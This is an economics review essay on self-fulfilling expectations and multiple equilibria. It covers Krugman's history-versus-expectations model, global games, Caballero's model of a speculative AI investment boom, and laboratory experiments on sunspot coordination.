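Increasing returns to scale can make growth self-fulfilling, but the model in *Growth Cycles* requires neither them nor externalities, according to the abstract of the version published in 1998. With a given set of designs, doubling labour and every kind of machine exactly doubles output. Some other models produce several growth rates by assuming that capital goods become cheaper when everyone is investing, but in this model they become more expensive. Basu and Fernald's finding of roughly constant returns is a serious problem for one-sector sunspot models, but not for this one.

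Whether the model of Evans and colleagues has increasing returns depends a little on definitions. A firm that pays a design cost once has a lower average cost the more it sells. An inventor also brings extra sales to the makers of complementary machines, who pay it nothing for them. Economists do not usually call this an externality, because the benefit passes through ordinary purchases. *Efficiency and Equilibrium with Dynamic Increasing Aggregate Returns Due to Demand Complementarities* (Ciccone and Matsuyama, 1999) shows that whether one-time costs at individual firms add up to increasing returns for the whole economy depends on how complementary the firms' products are. One could therefore say that Evans and colleagues have moved the increasing returns from the factory to the collection of designs, though they have still removed the assumption that the data most clearly contradict.

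A weakness of the numerical example is that it needs households to respond strongly to interest rates. Between the two permanent growth rates, consumption growth differs by 4.7 percentage points, while the interest rate differs by only one point. The households in Benhabib and Farmer's model would change their consumption growth by only about one point. With such households, invention would have to become far more profitable in a boom to sustain the same gap in growth. Evans and colleagues set the interest rates at 4% and 5% arbitrarily and say that the model is not ready to be applied to data. They also treat all capital goods as complements, although some are substitutes, such as minicomputers and desktop computers. In AI, a new model may raise demand for chips and software but reduce demand for a rival's model, and only the first effect supports the mechanism.

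### Waiting for the boom

Expectations can also affect when firms put inventions to use. In Andrei Shleifer's *Implementation Cycles* (1986), inventions arrive at a steady pace, but a firm profits from one only briefly before rivals copy it, so it wants to launch when customers have the most money. If it expects other firms to launch next year, and their profits to raise spending, it may earn more by waiting until then. Optimism about next year can therefore slow progress this year, and if enough firms wait, their launches coincide and produce the boom they expected.

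In *From growth to cycles through beliefs*, Gunn (2011) applies a similar idea to the information-technology boom of the 1990s. In his model, ideas about how to use computers advance smoothly, and firms adopt them by buying equipment and reorganising their work. His example is supply-chain management, which business schools and consultants already understood by the early 1990s. If firms come to believe that adoption is more valuable, they buy more equipment, output rises, and productivity rises later, which confirms the belief.

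Gunn finds that beliefs can be self-fulfilling only if the gap between the ideas available and the ideas in use is large enough. When ideas advance slowly, the gap is too small. Beliefs in his model never affect which ideas are available, so they could explain why companies suddenly adopt AI systems that have existed for some time, but not why a laboratory discovers how to build better ones.

### The big push

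Development economists had studied a similar problem since 1943, when Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that a poor country might stay poor because each firm was waiting for the others to invest. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) turned his idea of a "big push" into a formal model. Suppose each of a hundred industries could build a modern factory. A factory built alone would lose money because its customers are poor. If all hundred are built, the workers in each can afford the others' products, and every factory makes a profit.

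If the extra demand came only from the factories' profits, there would be no second equilibrium, because a factory that loses money reduces total income and so makes the next factory less attractive. For a second equilibrium to exist, factories must benefit other firms even while losing money. They could do this by paying higher wages, or by using a railway that is worth building only if many factories use it. An AI company that runs at a loss could similarly encourage investment elsewhere, but only through something like the salaries it pays or the power stations it helps to finance.

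### Krugman's condition

When both slow and fast growth are possible, the outcome may depend on expectations or on history. In the big-push model, it depends only on expectations. In many other models, an industry that starts ahead stays ahead, whatever people expect. Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations* (final version 1991), asked when each view is correct.

In his model, workers choose between an old industry and a new one. Pay in the old industry is fixed at 1 a year. Pay in the new one rises with L, the share of the workforce employed there. It equals 1 + β(L − L*), where L* is the share at which the two industries pay the same and β measures the strength of the external economies. This β is not the labour exponent of the previous section. If β = 1, moving another 10% of the workforce into the new industry raises its pay by 0.1.

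Workers can move, but moving costs more when many others are moving at the same time. Let q be the value of being in the new industry instead of the old one, measured in years of old-industry pay. Krugman's two equations are

dL/dt = γq and dq/dt = rq − β(L − L*),

where γ is the speed of adjustment and r is the discount rate. According to the first, people move faster when the advantage is larger. According to the second, being in the new industry must earn the normal rate of return r, through either higher pay now or a growing advantage later.

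Combining the equations gives a quadratic with the roots [r ± √(r² − 4βγ)]/2. If r² > 4βγ, both roots are real, and L moves steadily away from L*. The economy ends up entirely in the new industry if it starts above L* and entirely in the old one if it starts below, so history determines the outcome. If r² < 4βγ, the roots are complex, and L can swing from one side of L* to the other. People can then leave an industry that pays more today for one that pays less, because they expect others to follow. Either outcome is possible from a range of starting points that Krugman calls the overlap, and within that range expectations determine which one occurs.

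Krugman's example has r = 0.1, β = 1 and L* = 0.5. The condition is then 0.01 < 4γ, so γ must exceed 0.0025. If the new industry will pay 50% more forever, that advantage is worth five years' pay at a 10% discount rate. At γ = 0.0025, 1.25% of the workforce would move to the new industry each year in response.

Fukao and Bénabou (1993), in *History versus expectations*, corrected an error in how Krugman's paths end. Oyama (2008), in *History versus Expectations in Economic Geography Reconsidered*, explains the error. Krugman assumed that when the last workers reach the new industry, being there is still worth the full value of its higher pay, or five years' pay in the example. But the cost of moving depends on how many people are moving, so once everyone has arrived, anyone could switch at no cost. Being in one industry then cannot be worth more than being in the other, so q must be zero.

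The correction leaves the condition r² < 4βγ unchanged but shrinks the overlap. In the symmetric case, where L* = 0.5 and β = 1, the overlap's width as a share of the workforce is e^(−πr/√(4γ − r²)). The table gives the results for r = 0.1.

| Speed of adjustment, γ | Workforce moving each year for an advantage of five years' pay | Overlap, corrected | Overlap, Krugman's version |
|---|---|---|---|
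| 0.0025 | 1.25% | none | none |
| 0.005 | 2.5% | 48–52% | 47–53% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 42–58% | 35–65% |
| 0.025 | 12.5% | 32–68% | 8–92% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 20–80% | 0–100% |

Satisfying the condition is therefore not enough to make expectations important. At γ = 0.005 the condition easily holds, yet expectations matter only if the workforce is already split almost evenly. A new industry that employs 5% of the workforce is far too small for expectations to matter at this value of γ.

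### Patience, spillovers and speed

A high discount rate favours history because people care less about what others will do later. The rate is squared in the condition, so raising it from 10% to 20% means the economy must be able to adjust four times as fast for expectations to matter. Even enthusiastic investors may therefore be hard to coordinate on a distant future if they demand high returns from a risky technology. Weak external economies also favour history, since each person's pay then depends little on what others choose.

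Krugman finds that expectations matter more when workers can change industries quickly. If the workforce can change only slowly, pay will stay near its current level for a long time whatever people expect to happen eventually, so workers follow current pay. When change is fast, a worker who joins a small industry may soon be in a large one, so expecting others to join can be reason enough to move. By this logic, forecasts of AI progress should influence investments that firms can redirect within months more than those that take a decade, such as training a generation of researchers.

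Inside the overlap, the model allows many paths to either destination. The economy can move back and forth for a while before it settles. It can also stand still until, at some random moment, everyone starts moving to the new industry because everyone had expected this to happen someday. Krugman thinks most such stories are silly, but the model doesn't exclude them. Because it allows almost any path inside the overlap, it predicts very little there.

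Matsuyama (1991) obtained similar results in a model of industrialisation in which people choose between farming and manufacturing and cannot switch freely. History alone does not generally determine where the economy ends up, and optimism can often lift it out of a pre-industrial state. But Matsuyama also identified conditions under which the economy is trapped in that state, and even a shared expectation of escape would be wrong.

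Oyama adds that the symmetric case is misleading. Suppose the break-even share, at which the two industries pay the same, is 45% of workers in the new industry instead of 50%, and that γ = 1, which is very fast. Optimism can then fill the new industry even if nobody works there at the start, but once more than about 83% of workers are in it, pessimism cannot empty it. Oyama proves that when people are patient enough or move easily enough, there is generally one outcome that expectations can bring about from any starting point but cannot undo once the economy is close to it. In this model, that outcome depends on fundamentals, and it is the new industry if the break-even share is below 50% and the old one if it is above.

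### If the benefits arrive late

In Krugman's model, pay in the new industry rises as soon as more people join it. Adserà and Ray (1998), in *History and Coordination Failure*, assume instead that pay rises only after a delay, however short. Suppose you expect everyone to move to an industry that currently pays less. If you move today, you earn less until pay there rises, a loss you can avoid by waiting and moving later. Since everyone reasons the same way, nobody moves, and pay there never rises.

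Adserà and Ray prove that history then decides the outcome at any discount rate, unless moving later costs more. In Krugman's model, moving costs rise with the number of people moving at the same time, so workers have a reason to move when fewer others do. Adserà and Ray's result is therefore consistent with his, but it shows how much the outcome depends on an assumption about moving costs that looks like a technical detail.

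Adserà and Ray apply the argument to new technologies. A firm will wait for others if adopting a technology becomes cheaper as more firms adopt it, but has a reason to adopt early if it becomes more expensive. They suggest that this may be why software companies gave away early internet browsers and raised prices once they had enough users. Shortages can likewise help optimistic expectations come true, since a firm that expects chips to become scarce has a reason to order them before its own customers have appeared.

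### A changing world can remove the choice

A deeper problem is that multiple equilibria can disappear once fundamentals fluctuate even slightly, as *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) shows in a simplified version of Matsuyama's model.

Their example uses the price of oil. Suppose manufacturing needs so much energy that, at $1,000 a barrel, everyone would choose cottage production whatever others did. At a constant price of $999, everyone might stay in manufacturing because they expect others to stay. But if the price fluctuates, it could easily reach $1,000 before their next chance to switch, and others would then leave. So they leave at $999. Knowing this, people leave at $998 as well, and so on down. The same reasoning works upward from a price so low that everyone would choose manufacturing.

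The two chains of reasoning meet, so each person has only one rational choice at any price and for any division of people between the two sectors. A sunspot cannot affect the outcome, because two different expectations can no longer both be self-fulfilling.

In this version of Krugman's example, the new industry again pays 1 + (L − L*), with a discount rate of 10%, but each worker gets a chance to switch only once every four years on average. The last column applies Frankel and Pauzner's formula for very small shocks.

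| Break-even share, L* | No shocks: either outcome possible from a starting share of | Small shocks: people choose the new industry if its share exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0–69% | 0% (always) |
| 45% | 6–77% | 20% |
| 50% | 14–86% | 50% |
| 55% | 23–94% | 80% |
| 60% | 31–100% | never |

Suppose the break-even share is 45% and 30% of workers are in the new industry, so it pays less than the old one today. Without shocks, workers might all move in or all move out, depending on what they expect. With small shocks, they all move in. They still act on expectations about each other, but they no longer have a choice of expectations. In the terms used earlier, this is correct anticipation, strengthened by feedback between people's decisions.

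When workers can switch industries almost at will, history stops mattering too. The new industry wins from any starting point if its break-even share is below 50%, and loses if it is above. Oyama selects the same outcome by a different method. Krugman had concluded that fast adjustment lets expectations determine the outcome, but when there are shocks, fast adjustment makes it depend on fundamentals instead.

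Private information can have a similar effect, as in models called global games. Suppose an investment pays θ + s − 1, where θ is the quality of a technology and s is the share of investors who take part. If everyone knows that θ is 0.6, there is one equilibrium in which all invest and earn 0.6, and another in which none invest because a lone investor would lose 0.4. Now suppose each investor observes θ with a small private error. An investor who is undecided between investing and not investing can't tell whether the others' readings are higher or lower than hers, so she expects about half of them to invest. Her expected payoff is then θ − 0.5. Everyone therefore invests if θ is above 0.5 and nobody does if it is below, apart from a few investors whose errors put their readings on the wrong side of 0.5.

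Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann argue in *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy* that models with identical people exaggerate the problem of multiple equilibria, and that enough variety in individual productivity can also remove these equilibria from Matsuyama's model.

### How much survives

These results hold only under certain conditions. Frankel and Pauzner state that the fluctuations must be frequent and persistent. The fluctuations must also be able, at least in principle, to make each choice the best one whatever others do, because the proof starts from those cases. Frankel and Pauzner cite Benhabib and Farmer's two-sector model as one that lacks this feature and keeps its multiple equilibria. Their proof does not apply to the economy in *Growth Cycles* either, because its technology does not fluctuate. The second condition may well hold for AI. AI systems could become so useful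 that a company would buy them even if no other company did, or the technology could reach a dead end that would make it unprofitable however many companies were enthusiastic about it.

People must also be able to carry out the reasoning, trust others to do the same, and agree on details such as how the fluctuations behave. These conditions are demanding for investors who disagree about whether a technology will work at all. Laboratory experiments can partly test whether real people reason this way.

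The argument from private information also holds only if people rely mainly on what they know privately. A famous forecast or a share price gives everyone the same information, and if people rely on it heavily enough, they can again coordinate on either outcome. Guimaraes, Machado and Pereira (2020) note in their survey of this literature, *Dynamic coordination with timing frictions*, that global games played over many periods can have multiple equilibria too.

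In *Shocks and Business Cycles*, Frankel and Burdzy studied a well-known model of business cycles driven by "animal spirits". They found that the model has a unique equilibrium once payoffs fluctuate at all, but that expansions and recessions can still occur without large outside shocks.

The table above shows why. If 30% of workers are in the new industry and the break-even share is 50%, those workers all leave. If news about the technology lowers the break-even share to 45%, all the other workers join them instead. A forecast containing such news could therefore decide the industry's future, even though it changes the estimated break-even share by only five percentage points. A forecast with no information in it would not affect people who knew it had none. But few investors can tell how much a forecaster knows, and they may act on a guess if they mistake it for news.

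## Theory: models of the AI investment boom

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models how an AI investment boom that starts from a mistake could have lasting effects. If investors mistake a guess for real information and overestimate what AI capital will earn, they bid up its price and firms build more of it. The price falls once investors discover the mistake. But if firms have built enough by then, the economy keeps a larger capital stock permanently.

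Ricardo Caballero, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first drafted the paper in December 2025 and has revised it several times since, reversing a main result in one revision. The July 2026 version combines a technology, a theory of saving and a theory of investment.

### AI capital that does workers' jobs

Firms produce output, Y, with conventional capital, such as buildings and machines, and with labour, which people or AI can supply:

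Y = A × K_c^α × N^(1−α), where N = 1 + γK_ℓ.

K_c is conventional capital, K_ℓ is AI capital and K is their sum. N is the total labour supplied by humans and AI, and A is the level of technology. The human workforce counts as 1, and each unit of AI capital does as much work as a fraction γ of that workforce. In the numerical example in Caballero's Appendix H, α is 1/3 and γ is 0.42.

Normally the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, because each worker already has plenty of machines. AI can prevent this for a while. A firm with more machines than its workers can use well can spend its next dollar on AI capital, which supplies more labour. Firms keep machines and labour in balance, so machines per unit of labour stop rising and the return stops falling.

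The yearly payout on a unit of capital stays constant only in a middle range of the capital stock, K. While capital is scarce, wages are low and firms have no reason to use AI. At high levels of K, firms can use only a limited amount of AI capital because data and electricity are scarce and organisations adapt slowly. In the example, the payout falls until K reaches 1.19, stays at 0.089 until K reaches 1.44, and then falls again. In the flat range, a unit of AI capital earns as much as the workers whose tasks it performs.

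None of this involves increasing returns. Doubling the number of workers, the amount of each kind of capital and the limit on AI capital would exactly double output. Firms also do not make each other more productive.

### Owners who save more as they get richer

Workers in the model own nothing and spend their wages. Capitalists own all the capital, and they value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. Their utility at each moment is log c + θW, where c is consumption, W is wealth and θ is the strength of the desire for wealth.

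If their wealth is constant, they consume exactly what it earns, so c = RW, where R is the rate of return. They are content with constant consumption only if R = ρ − θc, where ρ is their discount rate. Solving the two equations gives

R = ρ / (1 + θW).

Capitalists require a lower return when they are richer. With ρ at 7% and θ at 1, they require 3.0% if their wealth is 1.30, but only 2.6% if it is 1.74. If θ were zero, they would require 7% at any level of wealth, and the economy would have only one steady state.

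Caballero emphasizes that AI shifts income from workers to capitalists, who save more. The interest rate formula includes capitalists' wealth but not workers' share of income, so this shift lowers the rate only if it leads capitalists to hold more wealth. They can do so because AI keeps the payout from falling.

### Investment that follows prices

Firms invest more when Tobin's q is higher. The capital stock grows at the rate ψ log q − δ, where δ is the depreciation rate and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to q. In the example δ is 5% and ψ is 0.4, so capital is constant when q is 1.13 and grows by 2.3% a year when q is 1.20.

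It follows that q is 1.13 in every steady state. A higher price can only be temporary, because it means capital is still growing. In the long run, a successful boom leaves the economy with more capital at the same price per unit as before.

### Low, threshold and high

In a steady state, the payout on a unit of capital, d(K), must cover depreciation and the return its owners require:

d(K) = q̄ × [δ + ρ/(1 + θq̄K)],

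where q̄ is the steady-state price of 1.13. The right-hand side is the cost of holding a unit of capital.

When firms first start using AI, at K = 1.19, the holding cost is 0.0904, above the payout of 0.0890. The payout then stays constant, but the cost keeps falling because capitalists are getting richer. By K = 1.44 the cost is 0.0868, below the payout. Beyond that point firms cannot use any more AI, and the payout soon drops below the cost again. The two are therefore equal at three levels of capital. The table takes those levels from Appendix H, and its other rows follow from the same equations.

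| | Low | Threshold | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.150 | 1.280 | 1.534 |
| Interest rate (%) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Output (low = 100) | 100 | 103.7 | 110.8 |
| Wage (low = 100) | 100 | 101.2 | 103.5 |
| Workers' share of income (%) | 66.7 | 65.0 | 62.3 |

If investors price capital correctly, an economy that starts below the threshold ends up at the low steady state, and one that starts above it ends up at the high one. Workers have more conventional capital to work with in the high state, so their wages are higher even though their share of income is lower.

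The feedback works through saving and the interest rate. More capital makes its owners richer, so they accept a lower return, and the lower required return makes it worthwhile to hold more capital. This doesn't require increasing returns, so Basu and Fernald's evidence of roughly constant returns to scale doesn't count against the model.

However, A and γ are fixed in the model, so firms install more AI but the AI does not get better. In the low state nobody uses AI, although the technology already exists. Caballero suggests that today's economy may already have left the low state. Even so, the model is about how widely firms deploy a known technology, and it does not explain how a forecast could lead to a discovery.

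### Could rational optimism do it?

In Caballero's January 2026 version, investors could move the economy from the low state to the high state just by expecting it to get there. The price of capital would jump, firms would invest, and the extra wealth would eventually lower the interest rate enough to justify the price. But if investors lost confidence partway, the price would fall and investment would collapse, confirming their pessimism.

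This works only if investment responds moderately to prices. If firms could expand very cheaply, the price would never rise far above the cost of building new capital. If expansion were very expensive, rapid growth would require implausibly high prices. Caballero called the paper "a possibility argument" and did not claim that actual AI valuations were fully rational. The first draft, Caballero (2025), suggested that people who call the valuations a bubble and people who call them justified may both be right. In February 2026, the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the January abstract in a post titled *you gotta believe* (2026).

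The 13 May version of Caballero's paper included a rational path to the high state. The 11 June version removed it, and the July revision explains why no such path exists. Between the low state and the threshold, capital earns less than it costs to hold, so anyone who buys it at a high price needs the price to keep rising to make up the difference. But a rising price draws more and more income into investment, until capitalists have nothing left to consume. Rational investors foresee this and refuse to pay the high price.

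The reversal seems to come from a change in how Caballero modeled capitalists' consumption. In January, he used an approximate rule in which consumption depended only on wealth, which did not ensure that consumption and investment added up to capitalists' income during a boom. In July, he had capitalists consume whatever income was left after investment, so the extra investment in a boom has to come out of their consumption.

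The change also determines whether the model meets Krugman's condition for when expectations can outweigh history, which is that the equations have complex roots. The roots are complex at the threshold in the January example, but with the July equations they are real for all parameter values, so history determines the outcome, at least near the threshold. For paths further from the threshold, Caballero has to assume that they neither run in circles nor drive consumption below zero too early, and verifies this numerically for the example.

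### What comes true and what does not

The January model had multiple equilibria, so optimism could be self-fulfilling in the strict sense. The July model has multiple steady states, but the only rational path from the low state stays there, so the economy can leave that state only if investors are wrong.

Investors mistakenly believe that capital earns an extra x percentage points a year, which they never receive. They also misjudge how much capital there will be. In the Appendix H example, x starts at 5, and investors price capital as if x would stay there. If it did, the capital stock would settle at about 2.5, more than twice its initial level. The capital stock actually ends up at 1.53, a third above its initial level.

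Caballero wrote in June that speculation "validates a destination, not a price". Suppose an onlooker had forecast only that firms would deploy AI widely. That forecast would come true, but it would have failed if investors had priced capital correctly. The onlooker's forecast could therefore be self-fulfilling even though the investors' belief, which caused the deployment, was false throughout. The episode resembles the temporary government programme that permanently moved the S-shaped economy to faster growth, except that here investors cause the shift by accident. In principle, a temporary subsidy could have the same effect without misleading anyone.

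### How much optimism, and for how long?

The belief has to be strong enough to make the high state look reachable. Caballero derives the minimum for any capital stock K below the threshold:

x*(K) = θ(d_flat − q̄δ)(K_M − max{K, K_AI}).

Here d_flat is the constant payout of 0.089, K_M is the threshold of 1.28, and K_AI is 1.19, the capital stock at which firms start to use AI. In the example, x* is 0.29 percentage points until K reaches 1.19, then falls in a straight line to zero at the threshold. Capitalists save more as they become richer, so a smaller false belief is enough.

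Meanwhile, the belief fades. Investors receive noisy evidence about the extra return, and since the true extra return is zero, the evidence gradually changes their minds. After t years the belief is

x(t) = x₀ / (1 + h₀t),

where x₀ is the initial belief and h₀ is the initial speed of learning. If investors start out believing in an extra 4% and h₀ is 0.2, the belief falls to 2% after 5 years and 1% after 15. It fades more and more slowly because each new piece of evidence adds less to what investors already know. Learning is fast if investors were unsure to begin with or if the evidence is clear, and slow if they were confident or the evidence is noisy.

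The outcome therefore depends on whether capital reaches the threshold before the belief falls below x*(K). Caballero gives an example of success with h₀ = 0.05 and one of failure with h₀ = 1. The examples are otherwise identical, with an initial belief of 5%.

| Years since the boom began | Belief if h₀ = 0.05 (%) | Belief if h₀ = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
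| 6 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

With slow learning, the boom succeeds. In a numerical solution with the Appendix H values, the price of capital jumps by about 5% at the start, and capital grows at about 2% a year. Capital crosses the threshold after roughly six years, when investors still believe in an extra return of 3.8%. The belief is no longer needed after that, and as it fades, the price drifts back to 1.13 without a crash. Capital first grows past 1.53 because investors keep overinvesting while they still partly hold the false belief, and the excess later wears out.

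With fast learning, the boom fails, even though investors' belief would take about 16 years to fall below 0.29%, the minimum required at the start. While the belief is only slightly above the minimum, it barely raises the price, so capital grows very little. Capital is still short of the threshold when the belief drops below the minimum. The price then falls suddenly, firms stop replacing some of the capital that wears out, and the economy returns to the low state.

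Greater initial optimism cannot always make up for fast learning. Optimistic capitalists invest more by consuming less, but their consumption cannot fall below zero, which limits how much they can invest. Caballero proves that if learning is fast enough, no initial belief can carry the economy to the threshold. Moderate optimism that lasts may therefore move the economy closer to the threshold than extreme optimism that investors soon abandon.

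Caballero's parameters are illustrative and not calibrated to any real economy. Some of the effects are implausibly large. At the start of the successful boom, capitalists cut their consumption by nearly 80%, and the interest rate jumps from 3% to about 7%, while capital actually earns a little over 2%. The long-run gain, by contrast, is a third more capital and 11% more output. In the January example, which used other parameters, the high state had 3.5 times as much capital as the low one. The examples show that the mechanism is consistent, but not how large its effects would be in practice.

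The result that workers cannot lose also deserves little weight. Wages in the model never fall below their initial level, even if the boom fails. But in the model everyone always has a job, and capitalists pay for the boom out of their own consumption. A real crash could also cause unemployment and defaults on the loans that financed the data centres.

### Other accounts of the same boom

*Speculative Growth* (2006), which Caballero wrote with Emmanuel Farhi and Mohamad Hammour, applied a similar mechanism to the American boom of the 1990s. High share prices encourage investment, growth eventually makes funding cheaper, and cheaper funding justifies the share prices. As Caballero describes the 2006 model, a rational path can connect its low and high states, so optimism can be fully self-fulfilling. The AI paper started as an application of that result, but it keeps only the funding loop and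 no longer has the rational path.

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offered a different explanation of technology booms in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). In their model, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be, and people learn about it while it is used on a small scale. Good news about its productivity raises the share prices of the firms that use it. But as the whole economy becomes likely to adopt the technology, its risks become economy-wide, and investors demand a higher return for bearing them, which pushes share prices down. The rise and fall look like a bubble in hindsight, even though investors in the model used their information correctly throughout and could not have predicted the fall.

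A crash in AI shares would therefore not show that investors had been foolish, or that their optimism had produced the technology. In both Pástor and Veronesi's model and Caballero's, prices rise and fall while the technology turns out to be real. Prices in Pástor and Veronesi's model mostly reflect what people are learning about the technology, whereas in Caballero's the economy would have stayed in the low state without high prices.

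The same ambiguity affects forecasts based on investment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates from investment that AI will add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. In its model, the risk-free interest rate rises by about half a percentage point. The estimate assumes that investors are well informed. If Caballero is right, much of the investment could rest on a belief in returns that never arrive, though it could still bring some growth. High investment and a rising interest rate are consistent with both accounts.

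Skills could also create a threshold. Firms may hesitate to invest in AI until enough workers know how to use it, while workers may hesitate to spend years training until enough firms have invested. As in the models of complementary investment, a forecast that both groups believed could lead firms to invest and workers to train, without either being mistaken about the returns.

### Short-lived chips

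Caballero's example assumes that all capital loses 5% of its value a year. That rate is reasonable for buildings but far too low for AI chips, which newer chips can make obsolete within a few years. Caballero showed in the May version that faster obsolescence can eliminate the high state, because capital must then earn more to be worth holding.

In the Appendix H example, the high state disappears if depreciation rises from 5% to only about 5.2% and nothing else changes. A greater capacity to use AI could restore it, but not if depreciation exceeds about 7.4%, because AI capital would then earn less than it costs to replace. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, since the faster depreciation also applies to buildings and machines, and AI makes up only 11% of capital in the high state. A model with separate depreciation rates for AI and other capital would be a better test. It might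 also change whether a boom brings capital to the threshold, since a boom leaves little behind if the chips wear out before then.

Expensive borrowing has a similar effect. In Caballero's May analysis, government deficits can use up the saving that would have supported the high state, and lenders can charge AI firms more as the firms run out of their own cash. With the Appendix H numbers, raising the required return by 0.2 percentage points would eliminate the high state.

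### Technology that improves

Caballero also pointed out in May that better AI can remove the low state, since firms start using AI at a lower level of capital. Rational investors would then take the economy to the high state without any false belief. The low state disappears if γ, the amount of work that a unit of AI capital does, rises by 3.5% in the July example or by 19% in the January example. A fall in γ of about 5% in the July example would eliminate the high state, and optimism could then have no lasting effect.

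A temporary overvaluation can therefore have permanent effects only if AI is good enough to sustain the high state but not good enough to make it inevitable. The width of this range depends on the parameters. By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, algorithmic efficiency has more than doubled each year since 2019, and the economy could pass through the range within a few years even if only a small part of such gains raises γ. In that case, the overvaluation would mainly bring forward a build-out that better technology was about to make profitable anyway, with little effect on the final outcome. However, rapid improvement also makes chips obsolete sooner, which makes the high state harder to sustain. The model doesn't show which effect is larger because it holds γ fixed.

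### Foreign saving

In the model, the interest rate falls because domestic capitalists become richer and save more. If a small country could borrow and lend freely at a fixed world interest rate, its capitalists' wealth would not affect the return that investors require. The cost of holding capital would then be the same at every level of capital, as when θ is zero, and there would be only one steady state.

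The mechanism is therefore more plausible for the whole world, or for an economy as large as the United States, than for a small country. Foreign saving could still help a boom in its early stages. If foreigners paid for part of the investment, capitalists could cut their consumption less, and the interest rate would rise less. But foreigners would then own some of the wealth from a successful boom, and their saving habits may be different.

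### One belief for everyone

The model has one representative capitalist, so all capitalists hold the same belief and revise it together. Caballero acknowledged this in June and expected that adding more capitalists and beliefs would change who gains and loses but not the basic mechanism.

Disagreement among investors could matter more than that for whether a boom reaches the threshold. If only some investors are optimistic, they can buy only as much as their wealth and borrowing allow. Sceptics may sell to them or refuse to lend, which holds down the price and slows investment. But disagreement might also keep a boom going for longer. When some investors give up, others who have seen different evidence may take their place, so optimism could last even though no individual stays optimistic for long.

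Caballero also simplifies the learning process by assuming that the evidence investors receive about returns does not depend on prices or on how much capital firms have installed. Real investors may take a rising share price as evidence that others know something, so their own buying could make them more optimistic. Their optimism would then fade more slowly, giving capital more time to accumulate. A falling price would likewise make them more pessimistic, and could end the boom before their evidence about AI itself had changed.

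## Laboratory experiments: do people coordinate on arbitrary signals?

In a sunspot equilibrium, people watch the same signal and expect one another to act on it. To test whether real people do this, experimenters build a small market with two self-consistent outcomes and show participants a random signal. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, they know the signal doesn't change the payoffs, so any effect it has must come through expectations.

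### A blinking square

*Expectationally-driven market volatility* (Marimon, Spear and Sunder, 1992) was the first attempt to test whether people coordinate on an arbitrary signal. In its economy, young people sell goods for money and spend it when they are old, so today's price depends on the price people expect tomorrow. In equilibrium, the price can either stay steady or alternate between high and low because everyone expects it to. A square on participants' screens blinked red in odd periods and yellow in even ones, and they could have used it to coordinate on the alternating prices.

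John Duffy reports in *Macroeconomics*, a survey of laboratory research, that participants ignored the square and settled on the steady price. The experimenters then gave prices a real reason to alternate by switching the young generation between three and four people for the first 16 to 20 periods, without telling the participants. Marimon and colleagues found self-fulfilling cycles only after people had experienced these real ones. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2012) report in *The Power of Sunspots* that participants in four of five sessions kept forecasting alternating prices after the generations stopped changing size. But the swings were smaller than before and tended to fade.

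The square probably contributed nothing. Its colours alternated strictly, so anyone who remembered a high price last period could forecast a low one without looking at it. The experiment is better evidence that an expectation can persist for a while after its original cause has gone. Investors who have seen years of real progress may similarly keep expecting it after the cause of that progress has gone.

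### High, low, sunshine and rain

In *Sunspots in the Laboratory* (2005), Duffy and Fisher produced the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria. Five buyers and five sellers could each trade two units. If the market price reached 150, the goods were worth more to buyers and cost sellers more to supply, which supported a high price. Otherwise both values and costs were lower, which supported a low price. Some traders did better at the high price and others at the low price. Before each of ten trading periods, the experimenters publicly flipped a coin to decide whether to announce "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low".

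In one design, a call market, traders submitted bids and offers without seeing anyone else's, and a single price then cleared the market. Prices followed the announcements in every session. In the other design, a double auction, traders saw bids and offers as they arrived, and prices followed the announcements in only four of nine sessions. Duffy explains that traders could use this information to try to push the price towards the outcome they preferred.

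Announcing "sunshine" or "rain" instead had no effect, even in the call market. The wording may not be the only reason. Fehr and colleagues note that participants who heard "high" or "low" had first gone through training that linked those words to prices, while those who heard "sunshine" or "rain" had not.

Share trading resembles the double auction, since investors constantly see what others are doing. Ordering chips a year ahead, without knowing how many rivals have ordered, is more like the call market. An arbitrary signal might therefore coordinate construction plans more reliably than share prices, although a market of ten people is weak evidence for this.

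### An economy with increasing returns

Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, built an economy closer to Benhabib and Farmer's. Six participants each ran a firm that was more productive when the other firms employed more workers. A firm's productivity was 2.5 if the others employed 11.5 workers or fewer on average, and rose to 4 as that average rose to 13. Participants forecast the others' average employment, and a computer hired the number of workers that would maximize profit if the forecast was right. Firms that expected low employment hired 6.25 workers, and those that expected high employment hired 16. Either expectation proves correct if every firm holds it, but each firm earns 8 a period in the high equilibrium and 3.125 in the low one.

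In each of 50 periods, the screen showed a randomly chosen forecast of high or low employment. The instructions said that the forecasts could be wrong and that the experimenter knew no more than the participants did. In six practice periods, however, the experimenters secretly set the other participants' employment to match the forecasts.

Employment followed the announcements, with some lapses, in nine of 12 sessions. In the other three, it drifted towards the high level once and the low level twice. In six sessions, participants were paid for profit, and in four of those they followed the announcements even though everyone would have earned more by ignoring every "low". In the other six, they were paid for accurate forecasts, which made the two equilibria equally rewarding, and they followed the announcements in five.

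Participants found it harder to move to the high equilibrium than to the low one because of the payoffs. In the sessions that paid participants based on profit, 89% of hiring decisions were close to the low equilibrium after a "low" announcement, but only 76% were close to the high equilibrium after a "high" announcement.

| Other firms hiring 16 workers (out of 5) | Profit from hiring 16 | Profit from hiring 6.25 |
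|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 or 5 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

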